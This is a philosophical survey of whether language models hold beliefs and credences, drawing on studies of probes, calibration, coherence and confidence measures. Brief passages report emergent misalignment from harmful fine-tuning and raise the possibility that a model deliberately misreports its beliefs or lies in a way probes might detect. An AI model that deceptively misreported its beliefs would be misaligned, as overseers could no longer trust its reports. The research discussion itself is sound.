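Goldstein and Levinstein consider the instability of models' answers potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. If a small change in the wording of a question changes the answer, no single set of beliefs and desires seems to explain the model's behaviour. This would be as much of a problem for credences, since Ramsey's way of measuring them requires reasonably settled preferences. One reply is that each session creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry of yesterday's agent. Another is that the model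 has one stable goal across all sessions, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply is risky because almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. Goldstein and Levinstein propose a better test in which the wording of a game's instructions is varied to see whether the model's strategy stays the same.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the worry that this rules out language models, whose weights stay fixed after training, by arguing that a model's activity responds to new information within a conversation. On Helton's view, then, a model's active states could be beliefs even if the information stored in its weights is not, whereas in people stored beliefs are usually treated as the standard case.

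People say, and mean literally, that ChatGPT answered their question. Cappelen and Dever argue that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so ChatGPT must have both. But people also say that a calculator gives the right answer. Such everyday descriptions are some evidence, though they seem too weak to show that ChatGPT has beliefs.

### The model and the character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that everything a chatbot says is best understood as role play. A chatbot that normally says the Earth orbits the Sun will say that the Sun orbits the Earth when asked to play Aristotle. On their view, the helpful assistant that answers by default is also a character.

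When a person plays a character, the beliefs fairly clearly belong to the person. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who thinks that bards should never have been let into court. The Queen's opinions help to predict what Roberta will say, so an interpretationist has some reason to count the Queen as having a mind. A reason not to is that everything the Queen appears to think can be explained by Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about how the Queen would behave.

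When a language model plays the character, it is less clear who would correspond to Roberta. If the network had its own beliefs and aims, they would explain the character's remarks, and Aristotle's astronomy would be only a performance. If it has none, nothing competes with the character's beliefs as an explanation, and an interpretationist has more reason to take them seriously than in the Queen's case. A follower of Fodor would instead ask whether the network stores its own record of what is true while it plays the part.

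In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They used probes to score the statements on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. They also had the model assert a statement, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it maintained its claim.

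Instructing a model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on the scores, and so did training it on 300 answers in the character's voice. In Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models, this training raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14 per cent of the time. This suggests that there was something like a performer whose beliefs were separate from the character's. But the separation was incomplete, because falsehoods the character would have accepted scored consistently higher than ones he would have rejected.

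A more thorough method had a larger effect. It trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on descriptions of itself as that character. After this training, Llama defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and the scores of those beliefs rose by 0.12. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested models with "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model malicious in general. Those models defended false claims 56 per cent of the time, but the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by as much as 0.28.

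The comparison is rough because the two cases used different statements. But someone who identifies belief with a pattern of behaviour would say that the thorough character training went about as deep as the harmful training, while someone who looks for an internal representation of truth would say it went less than half as deep. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as a convenient label for the two kinds of result together, and they acknowledge that their probes may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

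## Evidence from outputs: whether a model's probabilities are credences

Sturgeon and colleagues looked inside their models for signs of belief. Most researchers who want to know how confident a model is can study only its outputs, because companies rarely let outsiders examine the inner workings of their best models. These outputs include many numbers between 0 and 1, but next-token probabilities are assigned to tokens, not to the propositions that credences are about.

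### How researchers get a number

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) illustrate three methods with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask the model how confident it is. If a researcher types "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and the model outputs "75%", she records a credence of 0.75. This method measures what the model writes about its own confidence.

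She can instead ask a hundred times, in separate conversations, who directed the film, and count the answers. If 95 name Fincher, she records 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, she records 0.4. This measures how much the answers vary, so a model that made the same mistake every time would appear certain.

A researcher can also look at the next-token probabilities. If she enters "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?" and "True" has a probability of 0.75, she records 0.75. This measures how likely a particular word is in a particular place. For one-word answers, it matches the frequency she would get in the long run by sampling answers and counting them, provided that the program picks tokens strictly in proportion to their probabilities.

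The methods can give different results for the same model. The model might assign "Fincher" a probability of 0.98 but write "about 80%" when someone asks how sure it is, because people often answer that question with a modest round number.

### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. The scientists seem to be describing the model's state, and they support their statements with measurements, as if there were a fact to discover. Keeling and Street also reject two ways of reading these statements as shorthand. The statements can't just be about next-token probabilities, because researchers say that models are confident of all sorts of propositions, not only ones about the next token. Researchers also want more than useful numbers to print beside a model's answers. Many say that they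 want honest models, which report their own uncertainty faithfully. They also warn that a model could produce sensible numbers just by imitating a sensible person, which would be a problem only if the model had some confidence of its own to report.

Researchers use the word "beliefs" in different ways. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, uses it for the probability estimates in models' answers to questions, and does not assume that these match any internal state. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), by contrast, calls a model's predicted probabilities its "internal belief state". In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical blog post from January 2026, Jessica describes a speaker whose audience objects so often to the word "beliefs" that he ends up talking about "pseudo-probability vectors". She explains that decision theorists ordinarily call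 the probabilities an agent reports its beliefs. Some researchers probably mean no more than this, so readers have to check how each technical paper uses the word.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Keeling and Street also claim that models plausibly have credences, but that nobody has shown that they do. They take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and to be the same kind of state in models as in people. A computer could have such a state if credence depends on the computation and not on the material that carries it out, as Fodor held about belief.

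Keeling and Street set aside models' statements about their own confidence, because models learn in training to write as people do, and people often write that they are sure or unsure. A better argument would be that credences explain what models can do. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated building using typed commands such as "move left", and then describe the layout. Perhaps it does this using degrees of confidence about where things are, but it might instead use statistical patterns in language, and Keeling and Street think the evidence doesn't yet favour credences. Probes suggest that models carry information about which statements are true, but a state could carry that information without being a belief, and a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

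### One model at three temperatures

Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, the three methods may fail to detect them. A model picks its words partly at random, so when it answers "75%" it might just as easily have answered "60%" or "90%". Repeating the question helps. If most of a hundred replies lie between 93 and 97 per cent, it is natural to infer a credence of about 0.95, since a person with that credence might also say 93 one time and 96 another. But how widely the replies vary also depends on settings the user chooses.

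The most important of these settings is the temperature. A model first calculates a raw score for each token, which can be any positive or negative number. If the scores are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the temperature is T, the probability of token k is

e^(xₖ/T) / (e^(x₁/T) + e^(x₂/T) + …).

Suppose the question is "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", and the score for "yes" is 2 higher than the score for "no". If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "yes" is

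1 / (1 + e^(−2/T)).

At a temperature of 1, the model gives a probability of 0.88 to the answer that Fincher directed the film. At 2 the probability falls to 0.73, and at 0.5 it rises to 0.98. The weights and the question are the same in all three cases. If these probabilities were credences, a user could make the model more confident that Fincher directed the film by lowering the temperature, without giving it any evidence.

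Another common setting, called top-p, makes the program choose only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes some limit. If the temperature is 1 and the limit is 0.8, "yes" alone passes it, so the model will always answer "yes". A researcher who measured credence by counting answers would record a credence of 1.

Keeling and Street offer a reply on behalf of users of these methods. Developers typically train models at a temperature of 1, and training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities at that temperature fit the text. On this view, 0.88 is the undistorted figure, and the other two result from changing the scale after training. Similarly, a top-p limit of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Keeling and Street accept that this reply deals with the distortion, but point out that it gives no positive reason to think the undistorted number is a credence.

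The reply also works less well for a chatbot than for a model that has had only the first phase of training. In that phase, a temperature of 1 has a clear meaning, because the probabilities at that setting are estimates of how text continues. Later training rewards good answers instead, and the probabilities need no longer be estimates of anything. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on four-choice questions. Its probabilities matched its accuracy most closely when they were recalculated at a temperature of 4.1. At that temperature, a lead of 2 for "yes" over "no" gives a probability of only 0.62.

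It doesn't follow that the model's credence is 0.62. That is the figure an outsider should use when betting on the model's answers, and a different set of questions might call for a different temperature. If Pia is overconfident, her credence is still the overconfident one. One number fits the way the model was first trained and another fits its success rate, but so far we have no reason to identify either with its confidence. The order of the probabilities is more reliable than their values, because where "yes" and "no" are the only answers, a bigger lead for "yes" means a higher probability at every temperature. Outputs might therefore show that a model is more confident of one proposition than of another, even if they don't show how confident it is of either.

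### The Minimal Assent Connection

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about getting from tokens to propositions. They propose the Minimal Assent Connection, under which a model "minimally assents" to a proposition p if the probability that "yes" comes next after the question "Is it the case that p?" is high enough.

A model can also agree in other words, or avoid the question. Their full definition therefore adds up the probabilities of every way of assenting, from "sure" to "I couldn't agree more", and calls the total as(p). The total for every way of dissenting is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

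cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and other forms of assent have 0.12, while "no" has 0.06 and other forms of dissent have 0.02. The remaining 0.20 goes to evasions, such as saying that an AI model can't comment. Excluding these, the credence is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that using only "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice, which here gives 0.60/0.66, or about 0.91.

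Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. The formula correctly leaves out irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" does. They don't see how to include these words, because there is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably".

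Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out such phrases. A model should say that it is certain only if its credence is very high, so we need to know its credence before we can judge whether the phrase is appropriate. This is a good reason not to count "I'm certain" as extra assent, but the formula can still give strange results. Suppose a model answers "I have no idea" with a probability of 0.98, "yes" with 0.018 and "no" with 0.002. The formula gives it a credence of 0.9, although it nearly always replies that it has no idea.

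Models can also give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", though the two questions mean the same thing. Hofweber and colleagues choose one wording, but Keeling and Street would call any such choice arbitrary.

### Which models ought to be coherent

The formula gives a number for any language model, whether or not the model believes anything, so Hofweber and colleagues argue separately about which models have beliefs. They assume that models represent the world and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. Only beliefs are defective when they are false. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant, for example, has made no mistake if she isn't one. After the first phase of training, the only function of a model's internal states is to predict text, so a false representation that helped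 with prediction would not be defective. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs and, like a toaster, is neither rational nor irrational.

Later training can reward truthful answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think truth can then become part of what the internal states are for. They say the same of models suitably connected to the world through cameras, and of models whose developers chose the training text for its truth. They admit that human raters can reward only the answers they believe are true.

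If a model's states do aim at truth, its credences should obey the rules of probability. Hofweber and colleagues support this with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which relies on accuracy and not on bets. We can measure inaccuracy by taking the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squaring it and adding up the results. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. If it rains, the total is

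(1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.05,

and if it stays dry, the total is 1.45. With credences of 0.85 and 0.15, the totals would be 0.045 and 1.445, which are lower whatever the weather. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent rival that is more accurate in every case.

The definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. A model's credence in rain and its credence in no rain come from two separate questions, so they need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues say it is hard to know whether to call an incoherent model irrational, because it has learned from texts that contradict one another. They also restrict their definition to "revealed belief". If a model had learned to lie, the formula would measure what it was inclined to say rather than what it believed.

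### Tests of coherence

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson carried out an early test in 2023, described in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They trained 60 small T5 models on an artificial language. It had names for 200 objects and two other words, which in effect meant "comes before" and "comes after". Simulated authors, each with consistent opinions about the order of the objects, produced 100,000 texts for each model. To find a model's credence that one object came before another, Betz and Richardson left a gap between the two names and read off the probability the model gave to the word for "comes before". The language had no synonyms, hedges or evasions, so most of Keeling and Street's worries about words like "sure" and "probably" did not apply.

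The models' credences in a sentence and its opposite added up to 1, but they broke other rules. For example, a credence could depend on the order in which the model received two pieces of information. Betz and Richardson also required the credence that a comes before c to be at least the product of the credences that a comes before b and that b comes before c. This is a little stricter than the laws of probability. If the last two credences are both 0.9, the first must be at least 0.81 under this rule, but only 0.8 under the laws of probability. Some models failed in more than 15 per cent of cases, although every author they had learned from was consistent.

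Then the models wrote new texts, starting from sentences they gave high probabilities to, and trained on what they had written. Most of the violations became smaller. When Betz and Richardson introduced a fact that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on, models that were still training on their own texts accepted it and changed their other credences roughly as conditionalisation requires. Models that trained on the new fact alone became badly incoherent. Betz and Richardson call the successful models "noisy Bayesian agents" at most. The experiment shows that word prediction can produce numbers that behave somewhat like credences, but the models used these numbers only to fill gaps in sentences.

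Researchers now test much larger models, usually by asking them for probabilities in plain English. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models often break basic rules of probability when related questions are asked in separate conversations. Their probabilities for rival possibilities don't add up to 1, or they give different probabilities to the same event under two descriptions. Stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation, but coherence is easier to achieve there, because a model that has already written that the chance of rain is 90 per cent only needs to subtract to get the chance of a dry day. The models also did badly at updating their probabilities on new information when they didn't write out their reasoning.

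Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used medical cases to test whether models follow the rule Pia used when she averaged over whether a weather front would arrive. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease, how likely each possible value of some further fact was, and how likely the disease would be given each value. The average of these last probabilities, weighted by how likely each value was, should equal the original probability. The models were typically much further off than an ordinary statistical program trained on the true frequencies.

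*From Drift to Coherence* describes earlier experiments on a related rule. If Pia expects tomorrow's forecast, on average, to make her more confident of rain, she should already be more confident today. A coherent model's predictions should therefore not drift in a direction it could have foreseen, but the tested models' predictions did. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) notes that larger models break the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

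People break the same rules, so these failures don't show that models lack credences. But they do make it hard to say what a model's credence is. If a model gives a 90 per cent chance of rain in one conversation and 60 per cent in another, with the same evidence, it may have no single credence that it will rain.

### Tests of calibration

A person is well calibrated if 80 per cent of the things she is 80 per cent confident of are true, and likewise for other levels of confidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites early work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. GPT-4o's probabilities differed from its success rate by less than 5 percentage points on average after Kumaran and colleagues adjusted them.

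Good calibration requires very little knowledge. GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly in that study. A program that labelled each of those answers "64% confident" would have been almost perfectly calibrated, even though it could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless measure of confidence scores 50 per cent.

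Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, applied it to four models that answered without written reasoning. Their token probabilities scored between 62 and 80 per cent, depending on the model and the questions, while their stated confidence scored between 51 and 68 per cent. On one set of hard exam questions, Google's Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 out of 100 for more than 98 per cent of its answers, but all four models got fewer than half of those questions right.

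Models also hedge without being asked, by writing "probably" or "I think". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that they hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. A hedge was only a weak sign of error, since 64 per cent of hedged answers were wrong and so were 40 per cent of unhedged ones. Some of the questions left out information that the model needed, such as whom the question was about. Only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

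### Whether models act on their confidence

If Ramsey was right to tie credence to action, a number that has no effect on what a model does is unlikely to be a credence, even if it is accurate.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o first had to answer 1,000 questions. It then got the same questions with an option to decline and a warning that some might have no correct answer. It declined 56.6 per cent of them. The adjusted probability of its original answer was a much better predictor of which questions it declined than the difficulty of the question was. At a probability of about 0.77, it was as likely to decline as to answer.

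Kumaran and colleagues also intervened in Gemma 3, an earlier Google model. The model declined only 7 per cent of the questions when they added a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence, and 66.5 per cent when they added the opposite pattern. The pattern therefore affects the model's choices, but it is less clear that the pattern is confidence. They had found it by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with cases where the preference was weak, so it might simply be a tendency to answer.

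In a later study, Kumaran examined what a model's stated confidence represents. The models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then chose whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence nearly always predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, whereas token probabilities mostly predicted the two about equally well. Stated confidence could predict the choice even if it were only an estimate of whether the answer is right, because a model might decline whenever that estimate is low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The rest still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand behind its answer.

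If so, the number that better predicts whether an answer is true is not the one that better predicts what the model will do. Ramsey's definition favours the number that better predicts behaviour as the credence, because a person's credence is whatever guides her actions, even if it is badly out of line with the facts. But readiness to stand behind an answer also resembles the willingness to rely on a premise, which Williamson connects with outright belief. We can't tell from a single choice between answering and declining whether that readiness is a credence or an outright belief.

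We also cannot infer how confident a model is from a single choice unless we know what it is trying to achieve, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease. If it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, its credence that the patient has heart disease should be above 0.5. If it treats a missed case as nine times worse, the threshold drops to 0.1, so a credence of 0.2 would be enough.

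Yamin and colleagues found a way to compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions without knowing its aims. They asked for the probability that a patient was ill, and in a separate conversation asked the model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent probability of illness but diagnoses only one group, and more people in that group turn out to be ill. The model must then have used information about their health that was missing from the 30 per cent. All the models tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, showed some sign of this in each of four medical tasks, though the effect was usually small in the stronger models. Adding the stronger models' decisions to their stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for a smaller Llama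 model. Yamin and colleagues note that a model could pass this test and still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

The best evidence so far that models have something like credences comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability, some for a decision and some for a response to a bet.

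Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number for each case could account for all 16 answers. They estimated the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

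Weaker models were less consistent. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one in three, so a model should treat it the same as an instruction to act whenever the probability is above one in three. Weaker models often needed more confidence to take the bet than to follow the instruction. The difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model and the strongest of those tested this way.

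This is close to what Ramsey wanted from a credence, since one number explains both the model's statements and its bets. Someone who thinks beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour has good reason to say that these models have credences, at least about cases like these. A critic could reply that a spreadsheet would also pass the kidney test perfectly, by calculating each patient's risk from a formula and comparing it with a threshold the user entered, yet few people would say the spreadsheet was confident of anything. But the spreadsheet could not handle a game of Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder could also predict a strong model's choices in one area using only what they had learned from the other two. Whether this flexibility is enough for a mental state depends on which of the theories of belief discussed earlier is right, and Smolin and Wilder do not try to settle that.

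They also asked whether the stated probability is a property of the model or of a particular conversation. They had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So the same weights can lead to quite different degrees of confidence from the same evidence, depending on which words the model happens to pick while reasoning. A person's confidence can also depend on which considerations come to mind, but she doesn't reach five different conclusions at once.

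### Why models state guesses as facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students who guess on a hard exam. Some false statements arise in the first phase of training, because a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones on some subject will produce both. Kalai and colleagues argue that these false statements persist because most tests of models reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, that mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

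The arithmetic is the same as in the account of belief as a gamble on the truth. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model should answer only if its credence is above 0.9. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always answer, even at a credence of 0.05. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the makers of the main tests to change how they score uncertain answers.

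If they are right, a flat assertion from a model is much weaker evidence of belief than one from a careful person. The racegoer who picked horse number five at least said "I think", but training that rewards guesses does not encourage a model to add such a hedge. The model may not even have a settled credence behind the assertion. It could answer "number five" every time because its top-p limit excludes the other horses, and still state a different probability in each new conversation.

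Conversely, a model could have an accurate and stable probability without believing anything outright. Suppose that it gives a 70 per cent chance that Pia's battery is flat, that its 70 per cent estimates are right 70 per cent of the time, and that it accepts bets at exactly those odds. On the threshold view, whether it believes that the battery is flat depends only on where the threshold is. For a dualist, belief is a further question that bets at various odds will not answer. A test that psychologists have used on people would be more useful. We could tell the model that the garage has found a spare motor and ask again how likely the car is to be ready tomorrow. If its answer rose, it would be taking both possibilities into account. If its answer stayed the same, it would be reasoning as though the battery were certainly flat, whatever probability it had stated.

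## Evidence from inside the model: probes and edited facts

A model's answers depend on how developers trained it to respond as well as on what it represents, so researchers with access to its internal activity also look for beliefs there. They train probes to detect whether the model treats a statement as true. They also change a single fact in the model and check which of its other answers change, which is a fairly direct test for what Fodor called epistemic liaisons.

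### How a truth probe works

To train a probe, researchers collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the model and record the activity at one layer for the last word. They use the last word because information in these models only flows forwards, so at "Tripoli" the model has not yet processed "Libya". The record is a list of thousands of numbers. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant to get a score s, and turns the score into a number between 0 and 1:

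p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model itself doesn't change, and the probe receives only the model's activity, not the statement. In Churchland's terms, training searches for a direction in the space of activity along which true statements lie further than false ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early kinds of probe. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed the first kind, using 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning patterns specific to one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30B and added statements about capitals.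 At the fourth layer from the end, the best probes classified about 73 to 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the subject.

Hardly any of these statements contained the word "not", so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the same layer, accuracy fell from 82 to 37 per cent for scientific facts and from 77 to 46 per cent for companies. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A probe unaffected by "doesn't" would have scored about 18 per cent on the negated scientific facts, because nearly all its earlier correct answers would now be wrong. The actual score of 37 per cent lies between these two figures. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data for new probes, but accuracy on the negated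 scientific facts rose only to 57 per cent.

They compare these probes to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and then calls a cow on a beach a camel. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. Training on more negated statements would probably help with negation, but the general difficulty would remain. Researchers can only train probes on statements they can label with confidence, and most such statements are also widely believed, easy to check online and repeated in textbooks. A probe that detected "most people believe this" would do about as well on them as one that detected truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found consistent truth directions in capable models but not in weaker ones, similarly warns that its probes likely pick up a mixture of fact and widely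 accepted belief.

### Probes trained on consistency

The second kind of probe, from Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It uses pairs of statements, one the negation of the other, and relies on the fact that exactly one of each pair is true. If the probe gives the two statements the numbers p and q, training tries to make the following penalty small:

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80 per cent this way.

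When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, the penalty became very small but accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 per cent. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, they gave sentences without it an average of 0.97 and sentences with it an average of 0.04. These add up to almost exactly 1, as the formula requires, whichever sentences are true. Adding further rules of probability would exclude some of these false solutions but not all. For example, a probe could track whether a statement is both true and commonly believed, because the probability that it is both and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

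*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes training several probes together on larger groups of related claims. If no set of probes can achieve a low penalty, the model may have no beliefs about those claims, or it may have beliefs that the probes failed to find. All negative results with probes are ambiguous in this way. The failures of 2023 are evidence against two methods of measurement, but much weaker evidence against the claim that LLaMA had beliefs.

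Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and a system that only predicts text might similarly do better by keeping track of what is true. It might also do well enough without tracking truth. Biologists and philosophers have described environments in which an organism gains nothing by forming beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it is largely an empirical question which of these cases a language model resembles. But before researchers can answer it by experiment, they need to know what kind of internal state would count as a belief.

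### Four requirements

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein took up that question in a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They look for a way in which a model internally tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in working out what to write. In Fodor's terms, a true-or-false tag would work much like the belief box, and a graded tag would be like a strength attached to an inner sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

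The first is accuracy, which means that the representation should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. The unlabelled probes in the LLaMA experiment fail this test because they did little better than guessing. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and only true beliefs would explain that. They also compare the researcher to someone interpreting an unknown language, who has to start by assuming that the speakers are right about such things as whether it is raining, though not about monetary policy. They concede that a model trained on specially chosen text could have mostly false beliefs. Accuracy is therefore better understood as a way of finding beliefs than as part of what a belief is.

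Coherence requires the representation to treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and to extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", as we would expect from Fodor's argument from systematicity. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well on accuracy but failed on coherence for sentences containing "not".

Uniformity requires the same representation to mark truth in every subject. One that marked truths about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail. There is some evidence of such failures. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction representing truth could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity matters more for researchers' convenience than for whether a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that scattered representations would be hard to work with, but accept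 that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would in some sense have beliefs. Fodor's theory does not require uniformity either, since it defines the belief box by its role rather than its location.

The last requirement, use, is that the model should rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. Researchers could shift its activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the supposed truth direction. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that activity as a belief. In general the test is harder, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims: an honest adviser and a deceptive one will write different things, even though true beliefs are equally useful to both.

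*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a representation that seems to fail only the requirement of use. The paper studied how a model predicts sequences produced by a process with three hidden states. An example would be weather with hidden wet, changeable and dry phases, each making rain more or less likely. An ideal observer would work out after each day how probable each phase was. A probe could read the ideal observer's probabilities for the hidden states from the model's activity, even in its first three layers when the hidden state changed slowly. But swapping in activity from another sequence at those layers didn't change the model's predictions as it should have, so the model's output apparently did not depend on the information in that form.

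### Newer results

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four requirements. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activity that passes from layer to layer and on single attention heads, the small components that carry information from one word to another. In large models the probes distinguished true from false statements well, which meets the accuracy requirement. Pushing the activity along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models wrote, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on statements about a variety of subjects found directions that held across those subjects. Coherence was only moderate, as measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on sets of statements not used in training.

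The results were best for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories of belief. They name one, minimal functionalism, which is a version of the view that a belief is a state with the right causes and effects. Their conclusion seems reasonable for outright belief on such a theory, because people's beliefs are only moderately coherent too. It is less well supported for credences, because a credence has a place on a scale with other credences, and coherence would be the evidence that a model's internal tags form such a scale.

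*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier separated plain truths from plain lies with 94 per cent accuracy using the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model. The information was harder to find in later layers. A model that gives a false answer may therefore have represented that answer as false in one of its layers.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studied when a model retracts an answer it has just given. Probes showed that models tended to represent the answers they kept as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, even where this didn't match the facts. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards "incorrect", it retracted much more often and also began to add details, such as a person's birthplace, that it could use to check the answer. Pushing the activity towards "correct" suppressed retraction. These results are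 better evidence of belief than a probe's high accuracy is, because a probe that only detected what is true, or what most people think, should not predict which of its own mistakes a model will retract.

### A probe's 0.8 and the model's

Suppose a probe gives "It will rain in Paris tomorrow" a probability of 0.8. That number comes from the probe, which was trained to assign good probabilities to such sentences. Since the model had no such training, the probe's output doesn't show that the model has a credence of 0.8 in rain.

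A probe might make good predictions from activity that the model uses quite differently. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are excellent, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own.

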